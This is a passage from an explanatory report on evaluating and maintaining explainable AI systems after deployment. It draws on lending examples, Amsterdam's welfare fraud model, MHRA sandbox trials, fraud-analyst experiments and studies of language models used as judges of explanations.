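Letting users correct a model's reasoning hasn't solved the problem either. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Schröppel divided a language model's solutions to maths problems into separate steps. Users could trace how the steps depended on one another and correct a faulty one, and the model then redid the rest. Each of the 80 participants checked two right and two wrong solutions. Those who used the new format found it easier to use and more useful than the other group found ordinary reasoning. But they judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. Neither this difference nor the difference in successful corrections was statistically significant. The new format made the solutions about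 three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

A loan officer may find a good source more useful than a better conversation about the model. In the earlier case of the outdated debt figure, the officer could discover the mistake from a link to the dated record, but not from an accurate explanation of the score.

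## Exchange between developers, users and oversight bodies after deployment

When a loan officer finds that an applicant's debt figure is out of date, someone still has to correct it. Questioning a conversational system about the model doesn't change the record, the model or the bank's rules. Changing any of them depends on people and organisations passing on what they learn. This is slower than questioning the system, and information can get lost each time the problem changes hands.

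### One complaint, from applicant to supervisor and back

In the earlier example, the refused applicant's record still includes £8,000 of debt that she has paid off. She has to tell the loan officer which figure is wrong and give him proof, such as a dated letter from the lender she repaid. He enters the correct figure, her score rises to 0.50 and she gets the loan. If he corrects only her record, the bank will go on refusing other people because of debts they have already repaid.

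A loan officer who overrides a model needs to tell the developers what he changed and why. If he logs only the override, they can't tell whether he distrusted the record, the model or the lending policy. Suppose he writes, "Debt repaid on 3 May, record dated 31 March." The developers then know to check the record, and they find that the bank updates debts only once a quarter. When they rerun a year of refusals with current figures, the model approves 60 people whom the bank had turned down.

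The supervisor needs that number, the cause, the dates and evidence that the repair worked, but not the applicant's name or an attribution for her loan. It can make the bank contact all 60 people and ask other banks how often they update their records, which nobody inside this bank could do. The bank has to tell the 60 people what went wrong and what will happen to their applications. It also has to tell its loan officers to ask about recent repayments until the repair is finished.

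### The 2020 workshop

In February 2020 the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, charities and universities, held a one-day workshop on explaining models to people outside the organisations that build them. The idea came from interviews showing that explanations mostly served engineers, according to *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Partnership on AI, 2020).

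The 33 participants came from five countries. Fifteen developed machine-learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. Fifteen worked for companies, 12 for non-profits and six for universities.

Small mixed groups first tried to define explainability, then discussed finance, healthcare, media or social services. Every definition referred to the setting, the people involved, the purpose of the explanation and the need to condense. Bhatt and colleagues report these main conclusions:

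- **Context.** Developers can't design an explanation tool without knowing where people will use it. A decision comes out of a chain of models, data and human choices, and sometimes people mainly need to know about the process. One participant thought hospitals might come to employ specialists trained in both medicine and machine learning, who would translate between the two.
- **Uncertainty.** Doctors need to know how confident a model is, especially about rare diseases, and should ideally decide how confident it must be before it suggests one. A mortgage approver who can see which applicants the model is unsure about knows when to step in. But the probabilities that many models produce are unreliable unless developers check them against real outcomes.
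- **Interaction.** People should be able to control how much detail they see and give feedback that changes the model. Officials who check whether farmers comply with rules grow sceptical of a model if they can't override it. In one organisation, language models confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, and data scientists had no procedure for correcting this.
- **Behaviour change.** Designers should ask from the start how people will act on an explanation. Medicare, the American public health insurer, scored hospitals partly on how well patients felt their pain was managed, which encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids.
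- **Adaptation over time.** People change their behaviour in response to a model, and professionals build it into their daily judgement. Organisations should expect both and keep checking for them.

These opinions come from a day of workshop discussion and were not tested there. However, the mechanism described in the workshop's medical example of adaptation can be checked with simple arithmetic.

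### When patients follow the model's advice

In one example, a doctor learns that a model attributes much of a patient's high risk to her weight. The patient loses weight, but her hypertension (high blood pressure), which the model doesn't record, doesn't improve.

Suppose everyone has a basic risk of 4%, being overweight adds 4 percentage points and hypertension adds 10. In the training data, 60% of heavier patients and 20% of lighter patients have hypertension. The model sees only weight, so it learns the average risk of each group:

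- heavier patients: 4 + 4 + (0.6 × 10) = 14%
- lighter patients: 4 + (0.2 × 10) = 6%

The patient's true risk fell from 18% to 14% after she lost weight, but the model's estimate dropped to 6%. The estimate is now less than half her true risk, so her doctor may stop monitoring her.

The error is hard to spot while few patients follow the advice. If 60% of those who lose weight have hypertension, their average risk is 10%. When patients who have lost weight make up 5% of the lighter group, the group's true average is 6.2%, close to the model's 6%. If weight loss becomes a standard treatment and these patients make up half the group, the average rises to 8%.

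Retraining the model on the new patients would correct the average but not the individual estimates. It would give every lighter patient a risk of 8%, which is too high for people who were never overweight and too low for those who lost weight. The developers need to add blood pressure to the model. They are unlikely to realize this from data that omits it, but a doctor who measures blood pressure every day could tell them.

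### Why explanations go out of date

Data can also drift without anyone reacting to the model. If interest rates rise and the bank retrains its model on recent defaults, the applicant who was told to pay off £8,000 may do so and still be rejected. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data, so their output can become outdated and misleading.

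Rerunning an explanation method every month doesn't tell developers why the results changed. Stefanowski describes a way to investigate this using counterfactuals for groups. The method sorts similar cases into groups, finds a change that would reverse each group's decision, and compares these changes before and after the drift. If one group of refused applicants mostly needed less debt in March and more income in June, the developers know which customers the shift affected and which inputs to examine. They could then warn loan officers that their old advice no longer holds.

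A deliberate update can make users' decisions worse even when it makes the model more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so some of her decisions may get worse.

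Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, while working out the answer themselves earned nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

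Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the new version failed only on some of the old cases, such as small blue squares, players did better than with no update. When it failed on new kinds of object, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The researchers designed the game so that players couldn't judge the objects themselves. Loan officers can draw on their own knowledge, so an update might disrupt their work less.

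To measure the problem, the researchers define a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}$$

Suppose a bank's old model judges 800 of 1,000 loans correctly and its new model judges 850 correctly. If the new model gets 740 of the original 800 right, its score is 740/800, or 0.925. It has corrected 110 of the old model's mistakes and made 60 new ones, and loan officers can't tell from the improved accuracy figure where those 60 are.

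On real credit data, updated models scored only 0.66 and 0.63, depending on the type of model. The old models had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, which is probably a bigger jump than most updates to a deployed model. The proposed remedy is to train the new model with an extra penalty for new mistakes:

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

Here L is the usual penalty for errors, D is the same penalty counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ is the weight given to D. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. In tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

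Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored model updates to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people. In lending, two officers could then get different predictions for the same applicant, which would be hard to justify to her. A bank could instead give all its officers the same update and tell them which kinds of applicant the updated model handles worse than before.

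### Turning feedback into a model change

An explanation can show developers what to remove from a model. Stefanowski describes image classifiers that consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Maps of the pixels that influenced the classifiers highlighted the ties. Retraining from scratch would have been expensive, so the researchers tried several methods of removing an unwanted concept from a trained network. With most of them, the maps stopped highlighting the ties and the predictions became fairer between groups. Checking the predictions is more important, since a model's explanation can improve while its decisions stay the same.

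Developers also need permission to change a deployed system. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medical devices, has explored "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer sets out future changes and the tests they must pass. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the example of a National Health Service (NHS) tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The tool's plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. The measures used to monitor the tool, such as how often it invents facts, are also used to decide whether a change can go ahead, and a person must sign it off. Draft British regulations provide for such plans, but only for devices that an approved outside body must assess.

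Feedback can also make a model worse. Suppose loan officers keep overriding the model's refusals of applicants with high recorded debts because the records are out of date. A developer who sees only the overrides might conclude that the model gives debt too much weight and retrain it to give debt less. The bank would then lend to people who owe too much, and the records would still be out of date.

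Experts' corrections may be mistaken too. Octopath, a system that examines tissue samples, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. Staining suggested that many of these extra cells were dividing, so developers who treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have trained the system to miss them. A disputed correction therefore needs evidence that comes from neither the expert nor the model. The system's developer presented the Octopath figures at an MHRA workshop as an illustration, and they don't show that experts are usually wrong.

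Sometimes nobody makes the correction. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a workshop on monitoring medical AI which found that a dashboard could flag a problem without anyone knowing whose job it was to respond. Manufacturers and healthcare providers each complained that the other didn't engage. In the loan example, the bank would need to name the person who reads the officers' reasons for overriding the model and set a deadline for that person to reply.

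### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam explained its Smart Check model to people it might affect before using it. The model picked out welfare applications for investigation, in which investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model, with 15 inputs.

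In late 2021 the developers presented the model's purpose, data and bias tests to a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, and answered their questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to treating year of birth as a sign of fraud, and to processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications. In response, the developers removed inputs that might discriminate, but they continued building the model.

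The readable model let the council object to specific inputs, but it didn't prevent bias. In an early test, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training cases, which removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities. When the city used the model on real applications in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Staff found these faults by checking the model's choices, and the council could hardly have predicted them from a description of the model's inputs.

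The model had also been trained on earlier caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients.

The city reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the pilot, with fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The city had spent three years on research and development before the pilot. In November 2023 the responsible city official stopped the project because he couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The exchange and the live checks may have spared many applicants an unjustified investigation.

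The journalists' audit was also an exchange between organisations. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. This took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. A supervisor with legal powers to inspect the data would be in a stronger position.

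### Britain's regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products with a regulator to find out how the rules should apply. The MHRA's AI Airlock began with a pilot that ended in March 2025. Of 40 applicants, five took part and four finished.

OncoFlow matches cancer patients to treatment guidelines. Its developers surveyed 16 clinicians about the explanations they wanted from it. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. None wanted the system to leave out its uncertainty. The developers used the answers to refine features such as confidence indicators, and worked with the regulator on a plain-language statement of how the product works and what its risks are. The OncoFlow pilot didn't test whether the features improved clinicians' decisions.

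Another product, FAMOS, comes closer to the exchange needed for the loan complaint. This dashboard tracks the quality of a medical AI system's input data, the system's outputs and how often staff agree with them. The manufacturer can see anonymised trends for its product at every hospital, a hospital can examine its own cases, and the regulator can see combined trends.

In a trial with chest X-rays at two hospitals, staff in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. In its summary, the MHRA calls the Glasgow result a pattern of over-reliance. The case study is more cautious, which is justified because the Glasgow readers were all trainees, some of them working at night, while most Leeds readers had over ten years' experience. One person could also have driven the trend, and the analysis wasn't finished. Rising agreement could also mean that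 trainees were learning to recognise when the AI was right. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to check whether the trainees were accepting more of the AI's wrong answers.

Participants valued the access to the regulator. A product owner at Philips, which also took part, said in an MHRA press release that weekly meetings had sped up development. The main difficulty was time. Some companies found that planning the tests took longer than expected, and the independent evaluators heard that the schedule had limited how deeply the problems could be explored.

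A second phase with seven products ended in 2026. Its evaluators found that participants were very satisfied but wanted less administration. Their most consistent concern was that the programme had yet to produce clear guidance. The pilot had led to 40 recommendations, and the second phase led again to a recommendation that the regulator write guidance. The Department of Health and Social Care has since given £3.6 million to develop the programme, and a mental health strand opened to applicants on 23 November 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

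There is less to report from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which a second group of firms began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

### Whether a predictable model still needs explaining

However, in their account of the 2020 workshop, Bhatt and colleagues also suggest that people may need to question a model only until they are satisfied that it matches their own understanding, after which its predictability matters more than its transparency. Participants in a 2025 workshop similarly said that patients might need less explanation as medical AI matures, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*.

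Bansal and colleagues' game gives this some support. Players learned when to trust the AI without any explanation of how it worked, but they found out after every round whether they had decided well. A loan officer waits years for that feedback and gets none on the people he refuses. The players' knowledge also became much less useful when an update changed where the AI made errors.

A system's good record can also make its users less watchful. TORTUS, which drafts notes of medical consultations, reached a precision of 98.9% in real use, so a doctor would find about one error in every 90 items she checked. Participants in the MHRA sandbox expected users to check less carefully over time, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch, but they did not measure this behaviour.

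The suggestion is reasonable for professionals who use a stable model often and soon learn whether its predictions were right. They might not need an explanation of every prediction if they got one when a case was unusual or the model had changed. Bhatt and colleagues propose that explanations could later serve as evidence of possible failures. The suggestion doesn't apply to the refused applicant, who may encounter the model only once and so never learn to predict it.

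## What different kinds of evaluation can show

The experiments described so far gave people different tasks. Participants looked up facts about a model in the TalkToModel study, predicted a model's output in Mindlin and colleagues' study, and decided who was creditworthy in He and colleagues' study. A tool that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into three levels. "Functionally grounded" evaluation involves no people, only a computed measure of explanation quality. In "human-grounded" evaluation, people do a simplified task, and they needn't be experts. In "application-grounded" evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. For a lending model, the levels might look like this:

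| Level | Example of a good result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed measure | Removing the top-ranked inputs moves the score a lot | The ranking reflects how the model responds to that change | Whether anyone understands the explanation or decides better with it |
| Simplified task | Members of the public predict which applicants the model will approve | People can get this information from the explanation when the task requires it | Whether loan officers would use it at work or catch more mistakes |
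| Real task | Loan officers make better decisions with the explanation than with the model alone | The explanation helped these officers with these loans | Whether it would help other people, and whether it is true |

### Removing the most important inputs

A common test of feature attribution removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this measure, called comprehensiveness, alongside a companion called sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs. In outline, for the top k inputs:

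$$\text{comprehensiveness} = |f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k)|$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = |f(x) - f(x \text{ with only the top } k)|$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The applicant in the earlier example scored 0.40. Her expected score was 0.60 with only her income known and 0.55 with only her debt known, so removing her debt moves the score by 0.20 and removing her income moves it by 0.15. An explanation that ranks debt first therefore does better on this test than one that ranks income first.

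The two measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose the bank records her debt in two columns and the model uses whichever figure is higher. The test replaces any figure it removes with a typical, lower one. Removing one debt column changes nothing, because the other still holds her real debt. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0 for an explanation that ranks a debt column first and 0.15 for one that ranks income first. But if the test keeps only one input, a debt column gives a score of 0.55 and income gives 0.60. The debt column comes closer to the real score of 0.40, so the explanation that ranks it first does better on sufficiency, despite doing worse on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

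As with marginal Shapley values, removing an input can create an unrealistic case. The prediction may then change even if the input hardly matters in ordinary cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts such a test as valid only if the model's training covered the kind of alteration the test uses.

Some explanation methods pass a test because they were designed to. For example, SHAP always passes the test of whether attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Stefanowski also warns that good scores don't guarantee correct explanations, and cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed some of the inputs in a model's rules as the number of inputs grew.

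### Whether computed scores predict how people do

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether more correct explanations help people understand an AI system better. The 200 participants predicted a simulated system's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The data were artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Fewer people predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct, but not every difference in correctness affected understanding. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did well above chance. A developer who improves a faithfulness score therefore can't assume that users will benefit.

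Scores for image heatmaps have an even weaker record. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three automatic scores with how accurately people classified images with an AI system's help. The strongest correlation it reports is 0.22, so that score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. However, these scores measure whether a heatmap highlights the right object, so this result doesn't show how well a faithfulness test would predict human performance.

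A simulation of the user's task may do better. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains an algorithm to do the task with the same information a person would get, including the explanation. On three tasks, the algorithm did relatively well with the explanations that helped people and worse with those that didn't. But the people were also doing simplified tasks, and the researchers' own studies had only 20 participants for each type of explanation. If the algorithm fails, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, but even if the algorithm succeeds, people may overlook or misread that information.

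### Predicting the model or making the decision

People's answers on simplified tasks can mislead developers too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who were given explanations saw both types, one in each half of the session.

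In the first experiment, 183 people learned the meals' true fat content and had to predict the system's answer. In the second, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the system's advice with explanations, 19 had the advice alone and 18 had no help.

People who predicted the system's answers preferred the similar meals (62%), while people who judged the meals preferred the lists of ingredients (63%). Each group also trusted its preferred explanation more. Yet when the system gave wrong advice, people who judged the meals answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients. They did better with the explanation they trusted less, which is further evidence against using satisfaction to measure understanding.

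Accuracy on the prediction task was 64% with both types of explanation, so it did not reveal this difference. People doing that task did prefer the type that later helped people catch mistakes, but this may have been a coincidence. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer but can skip it when judging a meal. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that used similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention, though 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to be sure.

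The evidence on performance is weaker than the evidence that preferences reversed. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation, and overall accuracy on the meals didn't differ significantly between the types. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their realistic task was still fairly artificial, since the participants were paid online and had little reason to care about someone else's meal.

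*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds that a prediction task can't test whether an explanation shows people when the model is uncertain, which a loan officer would need to know.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on professionals doing their usual work. An online retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review the payments with inconclusive scores. Three analysts reviewed 200 past payments with the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with explanations from each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

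The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score (about chance), and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations slightly improved accuracy compared with the score alone, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Four of the same researchers joined a second study, which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. It used the same three analysts and explanation methods but made several changes:

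- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two extra conditions used fake explanations. One listed random inputs and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.
- The main measure was money lost, not accuracy.

The money measure is the cost of wrong decisions as a share of the revenue from perfect ones:

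$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{cost of wrong decisions}}{\text{revenue if every decision were right}}$$

The researchers counted the expected value of a customer's future purchases as part of the revenue. For a $100 payment, they put the cost of blocking a legitimate customer at $80 and the cost of letting a fraud through at $300.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Share lost, second study | Average time, second study |
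|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| With random inputs | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant inputs | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

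Accuracy is a poor measure here. Someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, worse than any result in the table. The score made the analysts significantly more accurate, mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate customers. They didn't catch more fraud, so the share of revenue lost hardly changed.

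The score also cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds would come from the drop in payments passed to a senior colleague, from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the averages include ten minutes for each of these payments.

Explanations brought no significant improvement over the score in either accuracy or money lost, and they slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones, although analysts felt more confident with the real ones and rated the information much lower when they saw the fakes.

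The first study, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations gave no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as finding a significant gain, and present the second study's result as a reversal. The two studies contradict each other more clearly on the score itself, which made analysts less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. The second study changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

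The study included only three analysts, the company's whole team for this work. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. They got no feedback that might have taught them to use explanations better. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to reveal a small benefit. The study found no evidence that these attributions helped these analysts, but other kinds of explanation might have.

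Even an experiment on a real task can lack the comparison needed to show whether explanations help. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite one in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own, but nobody tested the model without explanations, so the whole benefit may have come from its predictions.

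### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count such tests. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research papers. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people assessed each of these and set aside 16 as off topic. They found tests with people in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

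The true share is probably higher, because the researchers didn't search the full text of the papers and their search terms left out "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They argue that even if they missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers included a test of explanations with users, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible. The two counts cover different kinds of paper, but in both, most researchers hadn't tested their explanations on people.

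Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the intended users, and many asked little more than whether an explanation was "explainable" or better than an obviously bad one.

### Language models playing stakeholders

A newer shortcut is to have a language model rate explanations in the role of a stakeholder. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, each described in two sentences. The model rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation would help someone take the right next step), which produced 17,252 records. It rated explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity as the end user than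 as the developer. This difference may only reflect the prompt, which described the end user as having no technical background.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of 48 online participants, not real stakeholders in the four roles. The participants rated six explanations of predictions about one telecoms customer. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. It averaged the model's ratings over all four roles, so it can't show whether the model rates explanations as real managers or developers would.

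With four explanations and eight qualities, there were 32 pairs of average ratings, and their rank correlation was 0.693. This sounds impressive, but a high correlation can arise even if the model and the people disagree about which explanation is better. An invented example shows how:

| | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Explanation A, actionability | 3 | 2 |
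| Explanation B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Explanation B, actionability | 2 | 3 |

People might rate explanation A above explanation B for both clarity and actionability, while a model rates B above A for both. The rank correlation across all four ratings could still be 0.6, because both the people and the model give higher ratings for clarity than for actionability. In the real data, the model and the people ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity but almost in reverse for actionability (a correlation of −0.894). With only four explanations, neither result is reliable.

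The choice of judge also affects the ratings. The researchers repeated the text-only ratings with two other language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Simplicity ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude had a correlation of 0.797, but those from Claude and Mistral were essentially uncorrelated (−0.040).

Ratings of faithfulness are especially doubtful, because the judge couldn't run the model being explained. Its ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a test that removed the top-ranked inputs (−0.127). They were closely related to how stable the explanations were (up to 0.749), but this may be partly because SHAP did better than LIME on both. The prompt also named the explanation method, so descriptions of SHAP in the judge's training data may have influenced its ratings.

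Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at catching mistakes, so even a language model that perfectly predicted people's ratings could rate the worse explanation higher. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to screen many explanations and decide which ones to study with people, rather than to replace human evaluation.

### The case for cheap tests

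Screening is valuable because experiments on real tasks are slow and expensive. The second fraud study needed 3,500 reviews from three professionals to compare three explanation methods for one model at one company. Its results might not hold for another retailer, let alone for patients or loan applicants. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that requiring such studies for every new idea could slow research, and call for cheaper tests that predict what will happen in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed measures appropriate when a method is still immature or when experimenting on people would be unethical.

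*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI systems in general. Developers would use cheaper substitutes while refining a design, and reserve tests with real participants for systems close to deployment or for establishing how well people and AI work together in a new field.

A computed test can also detect a fault that a test of decisions would miss. The fraud analysts did about as well with random inputs as with real explanations, so their results couldn't have shown which explanations were true, but removing or changing the model's inputs might have. If an explanation ranks the applicant's postcode first, but no plausible change to the postcode moves her score, alone or together with changes to other inputs, the bank can reject the explanation as wrong without asking anyone to read it.

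A single bad score is weaker grounds for rejection. In the example with two debt columns, an explanation that correctly identified debt scored zero on comprehensiveness. Before discarding a method, developers should therefore check whether it fails several tests that use realistic changes. An unfaithful explanation might improve someone's decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reason, so for her a proven failure of faithfulness is enough to rule an explanation out.

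## Turning a stakeholder's need into a test

Once a bank has ruled out unfaithful explanations, it still has to choose among the rest, and the best choice for its auditors may not suit its loan officers. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao and colleagues asked two groups of people which qualities matter for which use. One group was 35 experts on explanation, nearly all of them researchers. Each considered one AI application, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis, and up to six uses of explanations within it. The other was 32 online workers who owned financial assets. They considered a tool for personal investment and rated five of the uses, leaving out model improvement. Both groups rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). These are some of the average ratings:

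| Criterion | Model improvement, experts | Decision support, experts | Decision support, end users | Auditing, experts | Auditing, end users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 4.78 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 3.59 | 4.37 | 4.19 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.81 | 3.89 | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 3.97 | 4.19 | 3.49 | 3.72 |

Completeness means an explanation covers everything the model uses, or helps people understand many of the model's decisions. Experts rated it 4.37 for auditing but only 3.11 for decision support, where the user has a single case to settle. Interactivity means an explanation can answer follow-up questions. Experts rated it 4.29 for decision support and 3.33 for model improvement. One expert reasoned that people who improve models have the skills to find the cause of odd behaviour without an interactive explanation.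 The ratings varied significantly with the use but not with the application.

These are opinions about imagined tasks, since nobody in the survey actually used an explanation. The experts may be right that loan officers want to ask questions, but asking may not help them. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the people who could question a language model abandoned correct answers most often. The six uses also leave out contesting a decision, so the survey does not cover what a refused applicant needs to challenge the bank.

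### Weights and minimum thresholds

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. If a tool scores $s_i$ on criterion $i$, and people rate that criterion's importance for a given use as $w_i$, the tool's total for that use is

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose a bank is choosing between a fixed report and a conversational tool, and has scored each from 0 to 1 on faithfulness, completeness and interactivity. The fixed report scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the conversational tool scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9.

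| Weights | Fixed report | Conversational tool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing, experts | 9.58 | 8.88 |
| Decision support, experts | 8.24 | 8.42 |
| Decision support, end users | 8.63 | 8.31 |

With the experts' weights, the report is better for auditing and the conversational tool is better for decision support.

But the second result depends on whose ratings the bank uses as weights. With the end users' weights, the report scores higher for decision support too, because they rated interactivity lower than the experts did (3.81 versus 4.29) and completeness higher (3.59 versus 3.11). Liao and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups varied their ratings from use to use. In a survey of 67 people, those gaps could easily be chance, so a bank shouldn't choose a tool based on such a small margin.

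Weighted sums have a more serious weakness: a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the conversational tool scores 0.4 for faithfulness but writes so fluently that it scores 1.0 for comprehensibility, while the report scores 0.5 for comprehensibility. With comprehensibility added at the experts' weight of 3.97, the totals for decision support are 10.73 for the conversational tool and 10.23 for the report. The bank would choose the conversational tool because it writes clearly and answers questions, even though it misdescribes the model more often.

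A minimum score prevents this. If the bank rejects any tool that scores below 0.7 for faithfulness before adding up the scores, it will reject the conversational tool. For auditing, the bank might also set a minimum for completeness, since an explanation could leave out an input that is illegal to use.

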